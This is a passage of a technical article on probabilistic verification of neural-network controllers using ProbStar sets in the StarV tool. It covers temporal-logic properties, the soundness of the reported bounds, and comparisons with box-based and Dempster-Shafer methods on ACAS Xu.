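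Some larger controllers scale better, because many of their neurons keep the same sign throughout a star. The exact analysis of the braking system, in which only the starting state was uncertain, took 12 seconds for five steps and 831 seconds for 50. Ten times as many steps took 67 times as long, far less than if the time had doubled at every step.

Filtering caps the number of stars, but in a long loop it can discard much of the distribution. After 20 splits of the noisy scalar loop, the average branch has a mass of about 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the threshold in StarV's published experiments. The upper bound for later steps must include all the discarded mass, since a discarded star could enter the unsafe region at any of them.

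Noise also increases the number of predicate variables. If the starting star has m variables and each disturbance has q coordinates, there are m + qN variables after N steps. A variable can't be dropped just because its effect on the current state fades. For example, α₁ has a coefficient of only 0.25 in the first row of the table, but the constraints of that branch still depend on it. Two noise coordinates over 50 steps add 100 variables, which is about the most that minimax tilting can generally handle reliably, as Botev's experiments suggest.

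The tail mass grows with the dimension. One disturbance over 30 steps, for example, or three over ten, gives 30 noise coordinates. If these are independent and each is cut off at three standard deviations, the input probability is 0.9973³⁰ ≈ 0.922. The upper bound on the failure probability under the full Gaussian therefore cannot be below 0.078, even if the analysis finds no failures and discards no stars. Cutting off at 4.5 standard deviations reduces the tail mass to 0.0002, and cutting off at 5.5 reduces it to about one millionth.

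### Why the plant has to be linear

The closed-loop step works because the plant maps affine functions of α to affine functions of α. The plant's matrices may change between steps, as long as they are known in advance. Air drag is not affine, because it depends on the square of the speed. If v = 30 + α, then v² = 900 + 60α + α², and no centre and basis matrix can express the α² term. An uncertain vehicle mass causes a similar problem even without drag, because the uncertain coefficient multiplies an uncertain state.

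Ordinary star sets can enclose such terms. NNV's documentation page *Neural Network Control Systems* describes support for nonlinear plants, such as a pendulum, and for hybrid plants, which switch between different equations of motion. NNV handles these plants with CORA, a reachability tool. Tran and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper that CORA divides the time between two control steps into smaller intervals, approximates the plant by a linear one on each, and adds an allowance for the error. NNV then feeds the last resulting set back into the network. But the error allowance has no probability distribution, so the enlarged set can give at most bounds on a probability, as with a relaxed ReLU.

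The controller, including any processing of its inputs, has to be piecewise linear for the same reason. A network that takes the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) as an input is not piecewise linear in the state, even if all its neurons are ReLUs.

The safety rule can also be nonlinear. Tran and colleagues defined safety in the braking system through the inverse of the time to collision, which depends on distance, speed and acceleration and contains a square root. They bounded this inverse on each reachable set, which is enough for a yes-or-no answer. Computing a probability would require integrating the distribution over a region with curved boundaries, which linear constraints on a ProbStar cannot describe exactly.

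StarV supports both continuous-time and discrete-time linear plants, but its probabilistic logic covers only sequences of sets at discrete times. If the control is constant between samples, the matrices A and B can reproduce the plant's state exactly at every sample, though they do not describe the state between samples. If samples are a tenth of a second apart, a car at 30 m/s travels 3 metres between them, so it could cross an unsafe strip 1 metre wide without being inside it at any sample.

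### Linear systems with thousands of dimensions

Without a neural network there are no splits, so each time step has only one star. The difficulty is then the size of the matrices. For a continuous system dx/dt = Fx, the state after time t is e^(Ft)x(0), where e^(Ft) is the matrix exponential. With 10,000 state variables, this matrix can have 100 million nonzero entries, which take about 800 megabytes in double precision, even if most entries of F are zero.

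An analysis rarely needs the whole matrix e^(Ft). Suppose that five predicate variables describe the starting states and that the safety rule concerns one output, y = hx, where h is a row vector. The analysis then needs only the five coefficients in he^(Ft)V and one number for the centre. The coefficients can be found by simulating the five basis vectors forward, or by a single calculation that starts from h and uses the transposed matrix.

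Liu (2024), in a master's thesis at the University of Nebraska, combines ProbStars with Krylov subspace methods, which make each of these calculations cheaper. To approximate e^(Ft)v, they use the vectors v, Fv, F²v and so on up to F^(m−1)v, where m is much smaller than the number of state variables. The Arnoldi iteration turns these into m perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix Q, and computes the small matrix S = QᵀFQ. Then

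e^(Ft)v ≈ ‖v‖ Q e^(St)e₁,

where e₁ is the vector (1, 0, …, 0). The exponential now involves an m × m matrix, and the large matrix F appears only in products with vectors, which are fast when most of its entries are zero. If F is symmetric, the Lanczos iteration does the same with less work and memory.

StarV includes a method of this kind, and Tran and colleagues report verifying nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions. The probability calculation stays small in such cases because its dimension is the number of predicate variables, not the number of states. If the Gaussian were untruncated, a single output y at a single time would also be Gaussian, so its probability of exceeding a limit could be computed from Φ without a ProbStar. ProbStars become useful when the initial set is bounded or a property involves several times at once.

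The Krylov approximation slightly changes the star's centre and basis matrix, so it adds a second error to the one from estimating the mass. The results do not imply that StarV can handle neural loops of the same size, because a controller would reintroduce the splits.

### Collision probabilities at run time

A robot can also compute ProbStars while it moves, starting from its latest measurements and looking only a few steps ahead. The short horizon limits the growth in stars and variables. Pramanik and colleagues tested this in a simulated apartment under construction, where wheeled robots shared the rooms with workers. A robot used a camera and a neural network to detect people, located them in three-dimensional camera data and predicted their movement for six steps. When an obstacle came within 1.25 metres, or when the predictions left the safety of a worker in doubt, the system computed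 a collision probability for each step:

| Obstacle | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another robot | 0% | 50.5% | 82.9% |
| A third robot | 0.3% | 12.4% | 89.3% |
| A worker | 0.9% | 15.2% | 96.8% |
| A static obstacle | 33.8% | 62.2% | 99.9% |

The reachability check took 0.03 seconds on average, while detecting people took 0.22 seconds and locating them another 0.30. Running the check only near obstacles reduced its total time from 28 to 12 seconds with one obstacle encounter and from 110 to 35 seconds with three.

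This speed comes partly from solving a much simpler problem. The neural network detects people but does not steer the robot in the reachability calculation, so there are no ReLU splits. The calculation takes the robot's speed and turning rate from its sensors and holds them constant. The robot's motion depends nonlinearly on its heading, through the cosine and sine, but the published algorithm computes these once and reuses them for all six steps, so the model is accurate only if the robot barely turns.

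The percentages are also hard to interpret as collision frequencies. The spread of the robot's starting star comes from the robot's length and width, not from measured errors in its position. Each step shifts this star without changing its shape, so the uncertainty about the robot is the same after six steps as at the start.

For the worker, the algorithm applies the same Kalman filter correction six times with the same measurement. If each correction halved the spread, six would reduce it to 1/64, but a forecast should become less certain further into the future. A model that added new noise at every step would produce this growth in uncertainty. Pramanik and colleagues do not compare the computed probabilities with how often collisions occurred.

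Brown and colleagues applied the idea to vehicles in 2025, in *Perception-based Quantitative Runtime Verification for Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems*. Tran and colleagues, describing this line of work in the StarV paper, write that the system derives a linear model of the motion from lidar and camera data while it runs. In 2025, neither the vehicle version nor the construction-site version was yet fully integrated into StarV.

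## Probabilities of behaviour over several time steps

A control loop fails if it enters the unsafe region at any step within the horizon. Adding the probabilities of being unsafe at each step usually overstates the probability of failure, because one trajectory can be unsafe at several steps.

The loop x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5 max(0, x(k)) from the previous section gives an extreme case. Its controller does not act on negative states, so without noise they stay constant. Let x(0) be a standard Gaussian and let states of −2 or less be unsafe. The failure probability is then 0.0228 at every step and also 0.0228 for the whole run, because the same trajectories fail each time. Adding the probabilities for steps 0 to 50 gives 1.16, which is too large to be a probability.

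With fresh noise of standard deviation 0.5 at every step, the overlap is smaller but still large. For the first three states, without truncation, the probabilities are:

| Unsafe at | Probability |
|---|---|
| step 0 | 0.0228 |
| step 1 | 0.0368 |
| step 2 | 0.0514 |
| steps 0 and 1 | 0.0166 |
| steps 0 and 2 | 0.0155 |
| steps 1 and 2 | 0.0278 |
| all three steps | 0.0137 |

The single-step failure probabilities add up to 0.111, but the probability of at least one failure is 0.065. Assuming the steps are independent gives 0.107, which is only slightly closer.

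### Safe at every step, unsafe at some step

ProbStars can account for the overlap because the states at all steps are functions of the same predicate variables. Consider the branch of the noisy loop on which x(0) and x(1) are both negative. There,

x(0) = α₁, x(1) = α₁ + 0.5α₂ and x(2) = α₁ + 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₃.

The loop is safe at all three steps if all three expressions exceed −2. Adding these three linear constraints on α to the branch's own constraints gives a single star, which is the intersection of the sets that are safe at each step. The values of α for which the loop is unsafe at some step form a union of three overlapping stars, each of which has one of the safety constraints reversed.

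A trace is the sequence of stars along one branch. Only events on the same trace can overlap, so the probabilities of different traces can be added, like the masses of a network's branches.

### ProbStar Temporal Logic

ProbStar Temporal Logic, or ProbStarTL, is a formal language for requirements that span several steps. In Tran's slides, its formulas have these building blocks:

- a linear condition on the state, such as x ≤ −2
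- "not" and "and"
- ○φ, which means that φ holds at the next step
- □[a,b]φ, which means that φ holds at every step from a to b, counted from the current one

The other operators follow from these. "Eventually φ", written ◇[a,b]φ, means that φ holds at some step in the window, so it is the same as "not always not φ". "φ until ψ" means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. Within two steps, this can happen in three ways: ψ holds at step 0; φ holds at step 0 and ψ at step 1; or φ holds at steps 0 and 1 and ψ at step 2. Tran and colleagues explain that StarV evaluates "until" by rewriting it with "always" and "eventually".

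The meaning of a formula on a trace is the set of α values whose trajectories satisfy it. A linear condition on the state at some step defines a half-space, so it adds one row to the constraints of that step's star. "And" intersects two sets of α values, and "or" takes their union. The next-step operator uses the star of the following step, and "always" intersects the sets for all steps in its window. "Not" reverses the inequality of a linear condition. In a longer formula, one first moves each "not" inward until it applies only to linear conditions, which turns "and" into "or" and "always" into "eventually".

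Take the requirement that the noisy loop is unsafe at two consecutive steps, starting at step 0 or step 1:

◇[0,1] □[0,1] (x ≤ −2).

StarV converts such a formula in two stages. The first produces a list of alternatives joined by "or", each consisting of conditions joined by "and", which Tran and colleagues call the abstract disjunctive normal form. In the example, the formula becomes (x(0) ≤ −2 and x(1) ≤ −2) or (x(1) ≤ −2 and x(2) ≤ −2). The second stage inserts the stars of a trace, which turns each alternative into a ProbStar and gives the computable disjunctive normal form. Summed over all traces, the two alternatives have masses of 0.0166 and 0.0278. They overlap where all three states are unsafe, and this overlap has a mass of 0.0137, so the formula's probability is 0.0166 + 0.0278 − 0.0137, or about 0.031.

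This conversion can produce a very long list. To stay outside a rectangular obstacle, for example, a robot must be to its left, to its right, above it or below it. Requiring this at every step from 0 to 50 gives 4⁵¹ alternatives, or about 5 × 10³⁰, before impossible ones are removed. A rule such as the cruise controller's safe distance is much easier to handle because it is a single linear condition, so requiring it at every step gives only one alternative, however many steps there are.

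### The probability of a union

Tran's slides compute the probability of the resulting stars S₁, …, S_n by inclusion-exclusion:

Pr[S₁ or … or S_n] = Σ Pr[Sᵢ] − Σ Pr[Sᵢ and Sⱼ] + Σ Pr[Sᵢ and Sⱼ and S_k] − …

Each sum counts every pair or triple once, and the signs alternate up to the last term, which is the mass of the intersection of all n stars. Every intersection is itself a star that combines the constraints of the stars that form it, so the methods for estimating the mass of one star apply to each term.

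The formula has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. An "eventually" over steps 0 to 10 needs up to 2,047 terms per trace, one over steps 0 to 20 about 2.1 million, and one over steps 0 to 50 about 2 × 10¹⁵. Many terms may be zero, because adding more sets to an empty intersection leaves it empty. But failures that last for many steps produce many nonempty intersections. The estimation errors also add up. With an absolute error of 10⁻⁵ per term, 2.1 million terms can give a total error of as much as 21.

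Simple bounds avoid this computation. The probability of a union is at least the largest single mass and at most the sum of the masses. For the three steps of the noisy loop, these bounds are 0.0514 and 0.111, and the true value is 0.065. Subtracting the overlaps of consecutive steps from the sum gives a better upper bound, 0.111 − 0.0166 − 0.0278 = 0.067. This bound counts a failing trajectory only at steps where it becomes unsafe or starts unsafe. Every failing trajectory has at least one such step, so the bound holds at any horizon.

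Sorting trajectories by their first failure also avoids the overlaps. In the example, the first failure comes at step 0 with probability 0.023, at step 1 with probability 0.020 and at step 2 with probability 0.022. These events are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to the exact failure probability, 0.065. If the unsafe region is a half-space, the trajectories on each trace that first fail at a given step form a single star, so a horizon of 50 steps requires at most 51 masses per trace instead of 10¹⁵.

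Subtracting the probability mass of "safe at every step" from the input probability would give the failure probability with only one mass to compute per trace. This method is less suitable for rare failures, because when the safe mass is close to 1, an error of one millionth in it is as large as a failure probability of one millionth.

Tran and colleagues write that StarV's approximate algorithm estimates a lower and an upper bound from the computable normal form, but they don't specify which bounds it uses. Tran states in slides that the probability is at least the largest single mass, which is the natural choice for the lower bound, but gives no formula for the upper bound. The sum of the masses would be a valid upper bound if it also included the mass of any stars removed by filtering.

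### Comparison with a method based on robustness

Tran and colleagues tested ProbStarTL on the cruise controller and compared it with an earlier method for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a widely used language for requirements on signals over time. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) compute how strongly a loop satisfies an STL formula rather than the probability that it does.

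They measure this by a number called robustness, which is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula. For "always x > −2", it is the smallest value of x(k) + 2 over the run. A trajectory with states −1, −1.5 and −2.3 therefore has robustness −0.3. "Always" takes a minimum over time and "eventually" takes a maximum. Both reduce to ReLUs, since

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Hashemi and colleagues use an equivalent expression with four ReLUs. They arrange the comparisons in a tree, so a minimum over 51 steps takes six rounds. This turns the formula into a ReLU network that takes a trajectory as input and outputs its robustness. A second network computes the trajectory from the initial state by repeating the controller and the plant once per step, and passes earlier states forward unchanged. Joining the two gives one network that maps the initial state to robustness. If the lower end of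 its output range is positive, every initial state satisfies the formula.

For a linear plant and a ReLU controller, one could also apply ProbStars to this joined network. Each minimum would split the α values according to which of two steps is closer to failure. This would add splits, but the final branches would not overlap, so the probabilities of those with negative robustness could be added without inclusion-exclusion. StarV instead computes the loop's reachable stars and then checks the formula on them, without building the joined network.

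Tran and colleagues report these results for one of the properties from Hashemi and colleagues' work:

| Horizon in steps | StarV: probability | Seconds | Neurosymbolic: robustness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9512 | 1.8 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 0.9512 | 5.9 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 76.0 |
| 30 | 0.9512 | 9.1 | 26.9 to 48.2 | 137.2 |
| 50 | 0.9512 | 29.0 | 24.1 to 44.3 | 356.7 |

StarV was 8 to 15 times faster. Its lower and upper bounds were equal at every horizon.

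In the neurosymbolic analysis, the robustness is positive at every horizon, so no initial state leads to a violation. StarV's result of 0.9512 agrees with this if it is the input probability, the mass of the starting star. The property then holds for the whole truncated input. If 0.9512 were instead the probability of satisfying the property, the controller would violate it about once in 20 runs, and the two results would conflict.

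The number supports this reading, because a Gaussian variable lies within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.98758, and 0.98758⁴ is 0.9512. Four is a plausible number of random coordinates, since the starting positions and speeds of two cars could vary while their accelerations start at fixed values. The limit of three standard deviations from the ACAS Xu experiments would not fit, because 18 independent coordinates would give 0.9525 and 19 would give 0.9499. The value is also constant at all four horizons, as expected if no trajectory ever violates the property. In StarV's ACAS Xu results for property 3, the violation probability also equals the input probability.

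Tran and colleagues do not state the starting set or where they truncate the Gaussian, so the match is strong evidence but not proof. A value rounded to four digits would alone allow a violation probability of up to about 10⁻⁴. The positive robustness rules out even that, provided both methods used the same starting set.

On this reading, the conditional probability of satisfying the property is 1, and the probability under the full Gaussian is between 0.9512 and 1. The difference of 0.0488 is the probability mass in the tails, which the analysis excludes, and not a computed probability of failure. The experiment is therefore a fair test of speed on a property that always holds outside the tails, but it does not test how accurately StarV computes the probability of a rare violation.

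### An "eventually" property with a falling probability

Tran's slides from February 2025 contain a harder cruise-control example, in which some trajectories do become unsafe. With D for the distance between the cars and D_safe for 10 + 1.4 times the following car's speed, the formula is

◇[0,T] (D ≤ D_safe and □[0,5] (D ≤ D_safe)).

The first condition is redundant because the window of the "always" operator already includes the current step. The formula is true if the distance is unsafe for six consecutive steps starting at or before step T. Evaluating it takes T + 5 steps, since the last window starts at step T.

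The slides give these bounds on its probability, conditional on the initial set:

| T | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.01902 | 0.01907 |
| 30 | 0.0121 | 0.0125 |

The rise from T = 10 to T = 20 is plausible, because a car that is closing in on another needs time to reach an unsafe distance. The fall from T = 20 to T = 30 is impossible if the loop, the starting set and the distribution are the same. Any unsafe window that starts by step 20 also starts by step 30, so the probability at T = 30 should be at least 0.01902, but the reported upper bound is a third lower.

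Tran's slides also describe the property in words, as a rule that an unsafe distance always persists for the next five steps. If this means "whenever the distance is unsafe, it stays unsafe", the formula would instead be □[0,T] (D ≤ D_safe implies □[0,5] (D ≤ D_safe)), and its probability could fall as T grows. But every trajectory that stays safe satisfies this formula. The probability of a lasting violation is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ at T = 10, and this formula could have a probability that low only if nearly all trajectories had brief violations that ended within five steps. That seems unlikely for cars whose distance changes gradually.

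The runs may have used different starting sets. The cruise controller is sensitive to the starting set, since a slower lead car changed the result from safe to unsafe in the NNV experiments. The positive robustness in the other comparison also suggests a different starting set or a property that does not concern this distance.

The algorithm could also be the cause. A longer horizon brings more splits, which can make the largest single star smaller even if the union does not shrink, and filtering can remove more of the unsafe trajectories. These effects can lower a valid lower bound, but they cannot bring a valid upper bound below 0.01902. If the settings were the same, at least one of the reported bounds is therefore wrong.

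The intervals are so narrow that, if their bounds were the largest mass and the sum of the masses, a single star would hold at least 97% of the sum at every horizon. That is hard to reconcile with persistent violations, because a distance that stays unsafe for ten steps satisfies several overlapping windows and is counted several times in the sum. The upper bound may therefore come from a different formula.

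The slides present work from a conference paper listed in MaRDI's *List of research outcomes* as *ProbStar temporal logic for verifying complex behaviors of learning-enabled systems*. They do not give the starting set, the distribution or the filtering threshold for any of the three runs. Without these settings, the figures are not enough to establish a trend over time or prove an error in StarV.

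Tran and colleagues also say that StarV can quantitatively verify temporal properties of the emergency braking system, but the StarV paper reports no probabilities for it. A rule that the distance to the obstacle must always exceed 2 metres could be expressed directly in the logic. The original safety rule, based on the time to collision, would first need a linear approximation.

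## Which parts of the guarantee are sound and which are estimates

A verification method is sound if every result it returns is correct. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) calls a method probably sound if its results are correct with a probability fixed in advance, such as 99.9%. StarV's violation probabilities meet neither standard, because they depend on numerical estimates with no stated confidence. Other steps of the computation are sound, and some useful conclusions depend only on those steps.

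### Propagation and splitting

In real arithmetic, exact analysis propagates and splits stars without error if the activation functions are piecewise linear, the plant is linear and its matrices are correct. But computers round each double-precision operation, with a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶, and these errors build up over layers and time steps.

Both branches of a split use the same rounded numbers for their common boundary, so rounding leaves no gap between them and loses no probability. Rounding can put a point on the wrong side of the boundary, but the neuron input there is very close to zero, so ReLU gives almost the same output in both branches.

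A margin can account for such shifts. If every computed output is within ε of the true one, moving the edge of the unsafe region outward by ε gives an upper bound on the violation probability, and moving it inward by ε gives a lower bound. On a branch where the output has standard deviation s, each move changes the probability by at most 0.4ε/s, which is negligible unless s is very small. Tran and colleagues do not describe such a margin in StarV.

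### Linear programs

StarV lets the user choose Gurobi or GLPK to solve its linear programs. These solvers use floating-point arithmetic and typically treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than about 10⁻⁶. The StarV paper does not state the tolerance used.

If the solver misses that a neuron's input can dip slightly below zero, the analysis skips a split and the neuron's output is wrong by about the size of the dip. A margin covers this error too. Wrongly declaring a star empty is worse, because the analysis then drops the whole star. This risk is greatest for very thin stars. A slab one millionth of a standard deviation thick can have a probability mass of up to 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is thousands of times the average estimated mass of the unsafe stars of ACAS Xu network 1-6. Some of those unsafe stars may well be thinner than the solver's tolerance.

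One can check an "empty" answer without trusting the solver. Whenever linear constraints contradict each other, some combination of them with nonnegative weights adds up to an impossible statement. In the earlier example of the accelerating car, the states with p ≥ 15 and v ≤ 6.5 were unreachable. The relevant constraints are

α₁ ≤ −0.5, α₂ ≤ 1 and −2α₁ − α₂ ≤ −2.

Adding twice the first inequality to the other two gives 0 ≤ −2. Solvers can return these weights (2, 1 and 1), and a short program can verify the sum using exact fractions.

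### When no violation exists

If an exact analysis keeps every branch and no output star intersects the unsafe region, then no α within the starting constraints leads to a violation, so the probability of a violation within those constraints is exactly zero. This conclusion requires no integration and holds for every distribution on the truncated set, so errors in the mean or covariance don't affect it.

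If the network is proved safe on the truncated set, this also gives a guaranteed bound for the full Gaussian. Violations can occur only in the tail, so their probability is at most the tail mass. For five independent inputs cut off at three standard deviations, the tail mass is 0.0134. However the inputs are correlated, it is at most 0.0135, the sum of the five separate tails. Cutting off at 4.5 standard deviations lowers this bound to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, if the network is still safe on the larger set.

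A safe verdict is sound only if the emptiness test is geometric, because a test based on estimated probability masses could discard a small unsafe star. An unsafe verdict is easy to confirm by running the network on one violating input.

### From masses to reported bounds

When some stars are unsafe, the reported bounds depend on estimated masses. The lower bound U is valid only if the estimated total does not exceed the true unsafe mass, and the upper bound U + D only if the estimates for the unsafe and discarded stars together are not too low. The inconsistent ACAS Xu results for property 3 show that the upper bound can fail.

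If StarV underestimates a star's mass and discards it even though it is above the threshold, the bounds become wider but stay valid, as long as D includes the star's true mass. The tail correction is also reliable for independent inputs, because 1 − p has a closed form.

### Krylov simulation and the time between steps

For large linear systems, StarV replaces the matrix exponential with a Krylov approximation. With m basis vectors, this approximation is exact for polynomials in F of degree below m. Its error in computing e^(Ft)v is therefore at most twice the remainder of the exponential series, which gives the standard bound

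2‖v‖ρᵐe^ρ/m!, where ρ = t‖F‖.

For ρ = 1 and ‖v‖ = 1, the error bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with 10 vectors and 4 × 10⁻¹² with 15. For ρ = 20, it exceeds 10¹⁶ even with 15 vectors. The actual error may be far smaller, but proving that requires more vectors, shorter time steps or a sharper bound. Tran and colleagues report no error bound for their nine large systems. If they had one, they could include it in the margin around the unsafe region.

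StarV's result covers only the sampled instants unless a margin also covers the time between them. Suppose the distance between two cars changes at no more than 10 m/s and the loop samples it every 0.1 seconds. Every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a sample, so the distance is always within 0.5 metres of a sampled value. The probability of a violation at any time is therefore at most the probability that some sampled distance is within 0.5 metres of the unsafe region.

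### The assumed mean and covariance

All the probabilities also depend on the Gaussian that the user supplies. In the car example, the untruncated probability of reaching the wall is 0.0036. If the true standard deviations are 10% larger than assumed, the probability is 0.0074, about twice as high.

Correlation can matter even more. The example assumed that the car's initial speed and position are independent. If they are jointly Gaussian, the probability ranges from 10⁻⁹ at a correlation of −1 to 0.023 at a correlation of 1. If each is Gaussian but their dependence is unknown, the probability can be as high as 0.043, and a better integration routine would not reduce this uncertainty.

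Goubault and Putot's method accepts Gaussian inputs whose mean and variance are known only to lie in given intervals. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) also treats the dependence between inputs as uncertain. A copula is a function that joins the distributions of single variables into a joint distribution, and an imprecise copula represents a set of copulas.

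### The objection that ProbStar is a hybrid

Goubault and Putot call ProbStar a hybrid method because it computes sets with a guarantee but estimates their probabilities without one. They support this with their reruns of StarV, in which the "exact" probability for network 1-6 changed with the number of processor cores.

Tran and colleagues use stronger language, writing that StarV's exact mode computes the "precise probability of safety violation" and listing ProbStar among the methods that verify ReLU networks with a formal guarantee. In the same paper, they also write that StarV "precisely estimates" this probability.

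"Exact" accurately describes the sets, because the true probabilities of the unsafe stars add up to the violation probability. A method that relaxes the network would leave a gap between its result and that probability even if it computed every integral exactly. But Goubault and Putot are right about the number that StarV prints. The formal guarantee does not cover it, because it is a sum of estimates with no error bound.

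The estimate can still be useful despite this objection. For network 1-6, StarV's estimates are all around 10⁻⁵, while Goubault and Putot's automatically refined analysis gives a guaranteed range of 0 to 0.0276. That range rules out a failure rate of 5%, but it is consistent with both one in a hundred and one in a million. StarV's estimates would be more informative if they could be trusted, but they also disagree with plain sampling on this network.

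### Confidence intervals for the masses

One repair is to keep the stars and compute a confidence interval for the mass of each of the K unsafe stars, allowing each interval an error probability of δ/K, where δ is the total permitted probability of error. By the union bound, the probability that any interval misses its star's true mass is then at most δ, even if the errors are correlated. The true total therefore lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits with confidence at least 1 − δ.

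The guarantee is statistical, so the method becomes probably sound. If the analysis discards stars, those stars need intervals too. The points used to compute the intervals must be independent of the points used to choose which stars to discard, or the selection could bias the result.

Bounding the sampling error can take many draws. Suppose the largest possible weight under minimax tilting is 10% above each star's mass. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the mass of each of network 1-6's 80,621 unsafe stars to within 1%, with 95% confidence overall, would take about 91,000 draws per star, or 7 billion in total.

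Estimating only the total takes much less computation. Let Mᵢ be the largest possible weight for star i, and M the sum of all the Mᵢ. Each draw picks star i with probability Mᵢ/M, draws a weight w from that star and records wM/Mᵢ. The expected recorded value is the total mass of all the stars, and no recorded value exceeds M. A single application of Hoeffding's inequality then gives 1% accuracy with about 22,000 draws, however many stars there are. The method needs a valid Mᵢ for every star, which is difficult to compute when a star has more constraints than variables.

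*BaB-prob* already combines neuron splitting with a statistical guarantee. Its soundness proof assumes exact probabilities for the linear bounds on each branch, but the implementation estimates them by Monte Carlo sampling and reports a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ for nearly all the test problems. *BaB-prob* has to decide whether a network behaves correctly with probability at least 0.95, which usually requires much less precision than measuring a failure probability near 10⁻⁵.

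### Boxes aligned with the Gaussian

Another repair is to use only shapes whose probability mass has a formula. Li and colleagues therefore cover the input space with boxes. They first transform correlated inputs into independent variables, so that the boxes align with the Gaussian's axes.

The algorithm starts with one large undecided box and repeats these steps:

1. It picks the undecided box with the largest mass.
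2. It runs the network on sample points from the box. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, it keeps mainly points near the boundary between them.
3. It fits a regression tree to the points, which cuts the box into smaller boxes.
4. It uses CROWN, a method that bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of its inputs, to classify each new box as safe, unsafe or undecided.

The total mass of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the violation probability. One minus the total mass of the safe boxes is an upper bound, which includes the tail. The samples only determine where to cut, so an unlucky sample slows the analysis but cannot invalidate the bounds.

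The network with two inputs shows how quickly this can work. Its outputs are unsafe when y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 1, and the mass of the violating inputs is 0.01925. The box 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 is entirely unsafe and has mass 0.0147. All other violations are in the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5, 0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, which has mass 0.0179 and is partly safe. The violation mass inside the starting limits is therefore between 0.0147 and 0.0326. Cutting the partly safe box into four equal parts gives one that is entirely safe and one that is entirely unsafe, which narrows the range to between 0.0161 and 0.0247.

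The remaining uncertainty comes from the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which boxes can only approximate in steps. A star can represent this line exactly, but the probability mass inside the star has no simple formula.

Li and colleagues prove that the undecided probability mass eventually falls below any chosen threshold. Their experiments use a weaker rule, stopping once the mass of each undecided box is below the threshold, so the total can be much larger. The bounds are still valid, though possibly wide. Li and colleagues describe no control of rounding errors, so their guarantee strictly holds only for real arithmetic. The same is true of StarV's set computations.

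### Dempster–Shafer zonotopes

Goubault and Putot divide each input's distribution into intervals with known weights. For independent inputs, every combination of intervals forms a box whose weight is the product of the interval weights. They propagate each box through the network as a zonotope, a star whose predicate variables have only lower and upper limits. The resulting weighted sets form a Dempster–Shafer structure, which assigns a probability to each set but does not specify the distribution inside it.

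Output sets that lie entirely in the unsafe region count towards the lower bound on the violation probability, and all sets that touch that region count towards the upper bound. Relaxing a ReLU can enlarge a set but does not change its weight. This avoids a problem with ProbStars, where relaxation adds a variable that has no distribution.

Goubault and Putot divide both inputs of the small network at zero, which gives four boxes, each with weight 0.25. Only the output set of the box with two positive inputs can reach the unsafe region, y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2, so the violation probability is between 0 and 0.25. Dividing the inputs into more intervals narrows this range.

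The method easily handles uncertain distributions. If an input has standard deviation 1 and a mean between −0.1 and 0.1, the lower half of its distribution lies below 0.1 and the upper half lies above −0.1. These two intervals overlap, but each keeps weight 0.5 and the bounds remain valid.

The disadvantage is that the method needs many boxes. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, Goubault and Putot divide the five inputs into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals, which makes 600,000 zonotopes. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) acknowledge that the earlier approach is conservative, meaning its bounds are wider than necessary.

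### Comparisons with ProbStar

Goubault and Putot compared their method with StarV's 2023 results. For property 2 on network 1-6, their method took 46 seconds on one core, with the numbers of intervals chosen by hand. On the same computer, StarV with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ took 425 seconds on eight cores and 1,489 seconds on one. The exact analysis took 3,614 seconds on eight cores and 12,542 seconds on one. Goubault and Putot's guaranteed bounds were about as tight as StarV's filtered ones. An automatic procedure took 112 seconds and produced a range of 0 to 0.0276, about half as wide as StarV's.

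For properties 3 and 4, the zonotopes gave a violation probability of exactly 1 for the truncated inputs. This is correct because every input in the tested range violates these properties.

Li and colleagues ran their own comparison on property 2, with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ for both methods. The table gives their results, converted to violation probabilities for the full Gaussian, and the times without parallel computing.

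| Network | Li and colleagues: bounds | Seconds | ProbStar: bounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0 to 0.0153 | 124 | 0.0028 to 0.0663 | 2,840 |
| 2-2 | 0.0084 to 0.0759 | 1,249 | 0.0196 to 0.1075 | 3,870 |
| 2-9 | 0.0001 to 0.0460 | 819 | 0.0003 to 0.1204 | 6,716 |
| 3-1 | 0.0279 to 0.0767 | 950 | 0.0305 to 0.0861 | 2,462 |
| 3-6 | 0.0178 to 0.0850 | 1,808 | 0.0208 to 0.1203 | 5,192 |
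| 3-7 | 0.0001 to 0.0764 | 1,818 | 0.0023 to 0.0884 | 4,187 |
| 4-1 | 0.00005 to 0.0383 | 884 | 0.0010 to 0.0850 | 3,120 |
| 4-7 | 0.0207 to 0.0866 | 1,604 | 0.0208 to 0.1215 | 3,918 |
| 5-3 | 0 to 0.0266 | 337 | 0 to 0.0460 | 1,307 |

The boxes gave a narrower range for every network because their upper bounds were always lower. ProbStar's lower bounds were higher for eight of the nine networks, although the one for network 1-6 is probably an error. Higher lower bounds are expected from ProbStar because it counts the unsafe part of a star that is only partly unsafe, whereas an undecided box adds nothing to the lower bound. ProbStar's bounds are estimates, so they provide a weaker guarantee than the boxes' bounds.

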